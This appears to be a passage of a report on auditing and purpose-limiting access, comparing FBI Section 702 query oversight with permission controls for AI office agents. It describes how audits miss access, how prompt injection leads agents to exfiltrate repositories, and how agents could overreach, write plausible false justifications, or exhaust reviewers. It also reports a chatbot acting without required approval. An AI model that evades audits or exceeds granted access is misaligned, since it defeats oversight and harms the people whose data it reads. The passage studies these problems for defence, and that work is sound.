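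| Period | FBI queries about Americans | Reviewed queries that failed the standard |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to November 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% (2021) |
| December 2021 to November 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% (2022) |
| December 2022 to November 2023 | 57,094 | – |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |

ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reports 7,413 queries for 2025. The 2021 peak came mostly from one investigation into foreign cyberattacks, so the drop in 2022 overstates the change in ordinary practice.

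### What reduced the violations

Until 2021, the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, so many violations came from staff who didn't know they were searching it. After the FBI reversed the default, queries about Americans fell sharply within three months, and the court saw no other apparent explanation for the drop. The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries. Reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper queries from batches between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI extended the approval requirement to every batch in September 2023, they found only two batch queries that failed the standard.

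A 2024 law went further by requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve each query about an American in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department to audit every such query. The department's Office of the Inspector General credits several of these measures with lowering the failure rate but couldn't separate their effects. The rate may also have fallen partly because staff ran fewer queries, if the ones they gave up were more doubtful.

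In the first year under the law, reviewers examined 9,089 queries about Americans and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the query standard itself:

| Reason for failing the standard | Queries |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Search broader than it should have been | 13 |
| Too few facts to expect foreign intelligence | 18 |
| Wrong purpose | 0 |

The last row could mean that nobody had a wrong purpose, or that the audit couldn't detect one. In a separate check of queries that FBI staff had not labelled as being about Americans, reviewers did find 43 with the wrong purpose, all run by one employee to find spam. That purpose broke the rules of the time but was harmless, and the employee had little reason to hide it. An employee looking up a former partner would write a more plausible explanation to hide the real purpose.

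The reviewers also couldn't easily check the facts, because they had no direct access to the FBI's systems. They worked from logs and written explanations, and sometimes asked staff about queries made weeks or months earlier. The inspector general's staff relied on those reviewers' rulings and didn't recheck individual queries. Later official figures rest largely on the same reviews, so they add little independent confirmation. ODNI reports 98.9 per cent compliance, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report, gives 98.5 per cent for April to November 2024.

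An audit can also miss a whole type of access. In August 2024, the Justice Department's lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's system that let users pick out the people who had communicated with a target. They concluded that using it counted as a query, but the system hadn't recorded its use. They thought most of these queries would have met the standard, because each narrowed an earlier search, but they had no records to confirm this.

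The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it after adding the usual prompts and records. The American Prospect (2026) reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court ordered intelligence agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the rules for queries about Americans. The court's opinion is still secret, and on 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the FBI and the Justice Department can't police themselves and wants agents to get a court order before reading Americans' messages.

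The reforms may also have discouraged legitimate queries. Employees spoke of "audit fatigue" and of "FISA jail", their name for the consequences of an improper query. Yet the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it had decided by November 2024. None of the employees interviewed by the inspector general's staff admitted to being reluctant to run queries themselves, though several had heard that colleagues were. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff worry that the FBI could miss a threat because someone decided not to search.

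### Which failures would an agent share?

Vague reasons are the easiest problem to fix, because an AI office assistant can write a detailed reason for every search with little effort, where a hurried person might type "f". But a detailed reason can still be false or incomplete. With Flock, lazy and candid entries drew attention to searches that deserved a closer look. An auditor would lose that warning sign if every entry, including those for bad searches, read like "to confirm the discount promised to this customer".

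Missing records should also be less of a problem. Michigan's database often had nothing to connect a nurse with a patient, whereas a company can link each of the assistant's calls to the request that started it. That link explains why the assistant was working on the customer's account, though it can't prove that a particular search was for that request. The FBI's filter shows the need for care in defining a call. If the assistant downloads a mailbox once and then searches its own copy, a log of calls to the mail server will show only one access, no matter how many searches follow.

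The base-rate problem also applies to AI agents, but its severity depends on how often the agent overreaches. Suppose an audit flags every improper access and 6 per cent of proper ones, as in the hospital calculation. If 5 per cent of the agent's accesses are improper, nearly half of the flags will be correct. If better training reduces that figure to 1 in 1,000, fewer than 2 per cent of the flags will be correct. Auditing therefore becomes less efficient as agents improve.

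Agents are easier to audit than hospital employees in one respect. Employees have different habits and motives, so an auditor who clears one learns little about the next. Many copies of an assistant run on the same model, so carefully checking a few hundred tasks can reveal a tendency they all share, which the company can correct everywhere at once. A sample of that size can catch common overreach but would probably miss a rare failure.

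People who review an agent's actions may also be unable to check the facts. An auditor can read everything the assistant read but may not know whether the salesperson already had the customer's address, or whether the manager would have objected to the search. The company could borrow Fabbri and LeFevre's idea and show managers each access to their mail, with the reason for it. Managers would know more about the messages than a central auditor does, but the list would have to be short enough for them to read.

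Prior approval is harder to transfer to AI assistants. The FBI ran 7,413 queries about Americans in 2025, few enough for a lawyer or supervisor to consider nearly all of them beforehand. A large company's assistants could make that many tool calls in a morning. If the company required approval for each call, staff would soon approve them without reading, much as hospital staff came to use the emergency override routinely. The same could happen if task certificates are so narrow that an assistant must ask for more access for about half its tasks.

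The threat of discipline doesn't transfer directly to an assistant either, because it has no career to protect. The FBI's change of default, by contrast, works without fear of punishment or a reviewer. The company could exclude managers' mailboxes from the assistant's searches by default, unless the salesperson names one. This would prevent most accidental searches and leave far fewer for an auditor to examine.

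## Can an open-ended task be bound to a purpose?

Writing one follow-up email is a fairly definite task, yet even there the AI assistant may come across a complaint that nobody foresaw. People also give agents much vaguer work. Consider three requests a salesperson might make to the office assistant:

| Request | When the needed actions become known | What a certificate written at the start can allow |
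|---|---|---|
| "Delete record 123" | When the user makes the request | Deleting that record |
| "Do what my manager's email asks" | When the assistant reads the email | Reading that email |
| "Improve our sales" | As the assistant chooses what to work on | Very little, or almost anything to do with customers |

The first request is the easiest to limit because it names both the action and the target. Zhu and Wang use nearly the same example. Their certificate allows the deletion of one named record, and the server works out what the deletion would affect before the deletion goes ahead. If the agent switches to record 124, the call violates the certificate. If the agent alters the call after the server's check, the call no longer matches the fingerprint the server took.

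With the second request, the salesperson in effect lets the manager decide what the assistant should do. The certificate can't simply take its limits from the email, because anyone who could forge a message from the manager could then control the assistant. The salesperson also has unstated limits in mind, and would probably expect the assistant to look up an order but not pay an invoice.

The third request leaves even the goal open. The assistant might write to customers who have stopped ordering, suggest lower prices or study why recent deals fell through. The managers' frank remarks about customers would be very useful for studying those deals. Staff calendars might help too, since absences could explain a bad quarter. A rule that allows access only for improving sales excludes little, because so many searches could be part of a good plan to improve them.

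### How soon a fixed certificate runs out

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step independently has a 5 per cent chance of needing a permission that nobody foresaw. The chance that the original certificate is enough for the whole task is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8 per cent. The average task would need an unforeseen permission at 2.5 of its steps. A five-step task with the same rate would finish on its first certificate 77 per cent of the time. For 90 per cent of the 50-step tasks to do so, the chance at each step would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent.

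The 5 per cent is an illustrative figure, and assuming that steps are independent probably understates how often the certificate is enough. Unforeseen steps tend to cluster, as when a complaint leads the assistant to the order, the delivery record and the earlier correspondence. Suppose the 50 steps form ten groups of five, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of being wholly unforeseen and is otherwise wholly foreseen. The certificate is then enough in $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of tasks, although the average number of unforeseen steps is still 2.5.

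A company can avoid these interruptions by writing a broader certificate, but a certificate for the task "improve our sales" would have to be so broad that it would hardly limit the assistant. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change an agent's permissions during the task.

### A new certificate for each stage

Zhu and Wang would use two certificates for a request to find duplicate records and delete one. A single certificate would have to allow deletion from the start, so the agent could delete a record while it was still searching.

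The same method works for the manager's email. The first certificate lets the assistant read the email and report the request in it. If the request is to send a colleague the new price list, the salesperson confirms it, and the next certificate covers only that message. A forged email could still fool the salesperson, but it couldn't give the assistant any authority by itself.

If asked to "improve our sales", the assistant could first study the sales figures and suggest some projects. Once the salesperson had chosen one, such as writing to customers who haven't ordered for a year, the next certificate could cover those customers' names and order dates. This makes the task much easier to limit, but only because the salesperson now chooses the goal. Someone must still decide what the assistant can read in the first stage. It might miss the best ideas if it sees only sales totals, but access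 to everything would let it read the managers' mail before anyone has chosen a project.

Splitting a task into stages helps only if the later certificates draw on what the assistant has learned. Five certificates for ten steps each are no better than one for 50 if every step still has a 5 per cent chance of a surprise. If better information reduces that chance to 1 per cent, all five certificates are sufficient in about 60 per cent of tasks. But the salesperson has to be available to confirm each stage, so the assistant can't finish the work overnight. Zhu and Wang also warn that an attacker could generate plausible requests for confirmation until the reviewers tire, and they suggest limiting how many requests an agent can make.

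### Putting a price on permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting an agent acquire permissions as it works. The agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowed permissions use up a budget that gradually refills. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything above the baseline. The idea of making riskier access use up more of a budget goes back at least to a 2004 report written for American intelligence agencies, which applied it to people's access.

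The cost per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_{g} h_g\, w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the power of permission $g$. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The factor $h_g$ rises if the agent has recently made many requests. The factor $s$ rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. It is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system refuses the third at any price.

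Suppose a coding agent that has read public comments, which are untrusted, has to repair some public software. It can borrow write access at once or diagnose the fault first:

| Plan | Permissions held | Cost per minute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose first | Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6 | 1.5, then about 14 | 93 |
| Borrow everything at once | Read and write for 20 minutes | 12 | 240 |

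When planning, the agent can see how much of its budget each permission would use. It saves budget by returning permissions early, so the least privileged plan also uses the least budget.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method and haven't tested whether language models respond to such prices. The October rerun of the tool-choice scenarios gives some reason to expect that they would, since labelling each tool's level of privilege and telling the agent to prefer the lowest made a large difference. But an agent could also save budget by doing the task badly.

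Charging for access would do little to protect the manager's mailbox, because the system charges by the minute and the assistant can search a mailbox in seconds. Even with $s$ at 3, six seconds of read access would use only 0.3 of the 600 units in the example's budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure rather than harm. Where misuse can't be undone, they recommend a ban or separate approval for each use.

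The forbidden combination offers firmer protection. In another of the paper's examples, a planted instruction makes an agent open eight private code repositories and try to publish their contents. The system blocks the attempt, even after the agent has lost access to the repositories, because the model has already read them. But the same rule could block ordinary office work. To write the follow-up email, the assistant might read the customer's last message, which is untrusted, and a confidential pricing note. It then couldn't send the email without an exception from the owner.

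The baseline can change over many tasks. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, an audit proposes that the owner make it permanent. This could entrench overreach, since an assistant that searched managers' mail for every sales project would appear from its record to need that access. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe, and leave the decision to the owner.

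### Taking tools away to see what the task needs

A more direct test of need is to remove a tool and see whether the agent can still do the task. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do this in a sandbox that they can reset after each run. They define how necessary a tool $t$ is as

$$N(t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{with } t) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{without } t)$$

while the other available tools stay the same.

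In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93 to 5 per cent without the tool for reading files, and to 8 per cent without the tool for creating reports. The agent used the command line in 31 per cent of runs when it was available, but removing it made no clear difference to the success rate, because the agent read copies of the logs instead. A company that granted agents the tools they had used in the past would have kept the command line.

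Testing every possible set of tools would take too many runs, so PRISM uses 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to train a model that predicts whether a task would succeed with a given set. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own tools, and assigns a new task to a role based on its description. When the assignment is uncertain, it grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user about the rest, which happened in 6.8 per cent of sessions.

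Across three benchmarks, this reduced the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 79.4 per cent with every tool to 78.2 per cent. On one of the benchmarks, Luo and colleagues also tested attacks with planted instructions. The share in which the agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2 to 6.1 per cent. The agents used models from 2024, so newer models might find more ways to manage without a tool or to misuse those that remain.

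PRISM also addresses access that is useful but unnecessary, which a rule based on purpose alone allows. If a draft written without the manager's mailbox is good enough, searching the mailbox is unnecessary, even if it would improve the draft. But someone has to decide what counts as good enough. PRISM works only with whole tools, so it can't protect the manager's mail if the assistant needs its mail-search tool to find a lost invoice. To do that, a company would have to run the same kind of experiment on individual mailboxes.

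The method suits tasks that recur and have a clear test of success. A sandbox can check whether an agent filed a bug report, but not whether real customers would buy more next year. Luo and colleagues note that the method also assumes a stable mix of tasks. If many new kinds of task appeared, agents would fail more often and users would have to confirm more requests.

### Narrowing access at each handover

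An agent can also give parts of an open-ended task to other agents, called subagents. The parts usually have clearer purposes than the whole. It is hard to say which records the task "improve our sales" requires, but a subagent that lists customers who haven't ordered for a year needs only names and order dates.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent pass on only the access a subtask requires, such as permission to read certain rows of a table. The paper adds that an agent may be fit to use a permission but not to judge who else should have it, so a company may need separate rules for which permissions an agent can grant.

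Agents aren't yet good at limiting access to what a subtask needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports tests on a benchmark in which a main agent assigns tools and files to subagents. Precision is roughly the share of the granted access that the subtask needed. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a precision of 59.9 per cent for tools and 35.4 per cent for files and folders. Training raised these figures to 73.3 and 59.5 per cent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45.0 to 56.6 per cent.

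The training examples came from written procedures that state which tools and files each step requires. Training on an existing collection of tool-use examples instead lowered precision for tools to 42.3 per cent, probably because a successful run shows which files an agent opened but not which it needed. But companies are least likely to have written procedures for the most open-ended work.

Narrowing the subagents' access doesn't narrow the main agent's. If one subagent reports on complaints and another on late payments, the main agent receives both reports and can combine them. It also has to hold, or be able to request, all the access it gives them. Parkinson and colleagues make subagents share the main agent's budget and its record of sensitive and untrusted data, so an agent can't escape its limits by splitting up the work.

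A misunderstanding can also grow as agents pass a task along. The office assistant might turn "improve our sales" into "find out which customers may leave", and a subagent might turn that into "search all staff mail for complaints". Each version is a plausible reading of the one before, but the salesperson never asked for the search. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this can happen when every agent in a chain carries out any instruction that doesn't clearly break a rule. They want agents to question a permitted but ambiguous request, or ask a person to confirm it.

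### Asking the user, again and again

Most of these remedies require somebody to approve the agent's requests for more access. In the earlier calculation, each task had an average of 2.5 unforeseen steps. An employee whose assistant did 20 such tasks a day could receive 50 requests, and might soon approve them as routinely as hospital staff used the emergency override.

Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that the users were careless. To find out, researchers would have to mix in requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people who receive too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too much.

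Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended to either ask the user very often or let a language model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

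One of the tests closely resembles the follow-up email. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. That inference would be right for a salesperson who had asked for a draft. But the setting implied that the user would decide, and users could only turn off the automatic approval by blocking the tool entirely.

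Combining requests can reduce the number of interruptions and make a suspicious pattern easier to see. In Parkinson and colleagues' example of the planted instruction, the system grants a permission only if the remaining budget could cover the new total cost for another ten minutes. The ninth repository would fail this test, so the system refers that request to the owner and adds the agent's next 21 requests to it. The owner sees one request for 22 repositories, which looks very odd for a task that only involves summarising public comments. Parkinson and colleagues advise basing the explanation in such a request on facts the system has recorded, because an attacker may control the agent's own explanation.

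Users also need to be able to change or revoke a permission later, especially if a task runs for weeks. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly allowed this.

### Broad purposes in data protection law

The GDPR doesn't allow an organisation to avoid these problems by declaring a very broad purpose. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and not to process it further in a way incompatible with them. When an organisation wants to use the data for a new purpose, and has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to consider factors including the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and any safeguards.

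Suppose the company holds payment histories to manage invoices, and the office assistant uses them to decide which customers should be offered a more expensive plan. "Improve our sales" describes the company's aim, but customers can learn very little from it about what will happen to their data. The company would need to state a narrower purpose, such as offering upgrades on the basis of payment records, and then consider whether that purpose is compatible with managing invoices. Reminding a customer about an unpaid invoice would be much easier to justify.

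The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this question in a January 2026 report that it describes as early thoughts. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that organisations might set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent could do. It says that specifying a purpose for each stage of processing helps an organisation understand and demonstrate what it is doing. It also says organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

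The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply this to agents. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may access for a given purpose. Others preferred to give the agent more information from the start, because context helps it perform better. The ICO accepts that open-ended agents may make data minimisation harder, but it doesn't relax the requirement.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that an agent's purpose can't be "too wide" independently of its programming, because the agent's instructions and tools strictly limit it. On their view, if an agent reads more than it needs, the developer has failed to restrict its access. They are right that the developer can restrict access, and the ICO also recommends choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully. But the ICO is concerned about purposes that organisations set, not ones that an agent widens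 by itself. If a company tells its assistant to improve sales and lets it search every mailbox, the tools limit what the assistant can do, but the purpose is still too broad to show which mailboxes it needs.

Osmond and Jego's criticism of the EU's AI Act is more persuasive. The act regulates AI systems partly by their "intended purpose", which assumes that a developer can say in advance what a system is for. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so a developer can't foresee all of them.

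The practical advice for companies is to be specific. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, suggests limiting a support agent to contact details and recent transactions related to the request. A purchasing agent might need only a supplier's risk score, not its full litigation files. Such rules are easy to write for an agent with one job. A general office assistant would need a separate set for each purpose, so the law favours breaking its task into parts specific enough to limit, as staged certificates do.

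### Judgement where the instructions run out

Nobody can write down in advance everything that "improve our sales" leaves out. The alternative is to train the agent to work out what is missing. OpenAI emphasised this on 29 October 2026, when it updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models must understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

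Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent and has a new section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Another of the five values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. A model that behaved this way would probably realise that the salesperson wanted ideas and perhaps some drafts, not a search of managers' mail or a sudden price cut. It could apply the same judgement to a situation nobody had foreseen, without asking for approval at every step.

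The main objection is that the Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants but can't stop a model from doing something else. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the updated version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. These tests can show how often a model complied in the situations they covered, whereas a server that blocks a mailbox will refuse every call to it, including calls in situations that nobody tested.

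The guidance may also help least in difficult cases, where an agent needs it most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document solid overall but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard ones. Open-ended work involves many of these cases, such as whether the assistant should read a manager's private notes to find out why a major customer left.

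Long tasks are hard for judgement as well as for certificates. If an agent has an independent 99 per cent chance of making the right decision at each step, it gets every step right in only about 60 per cent of 50-step tasks. A wrong decision to read the manager's notes would also be as hard to notice as an overly broad certificate, because it might lead to a better sales plan.

A company could still let the assistant choose which ideas to pursue while the server restricts it to order histories, sales figures and unsent drafts. Those limits would hold no matter how the assistant interpreted its task. But the company couldn't derive them from "improve our sales". It would have to decide which information the assistant should never use for that purpose, however much it might help.
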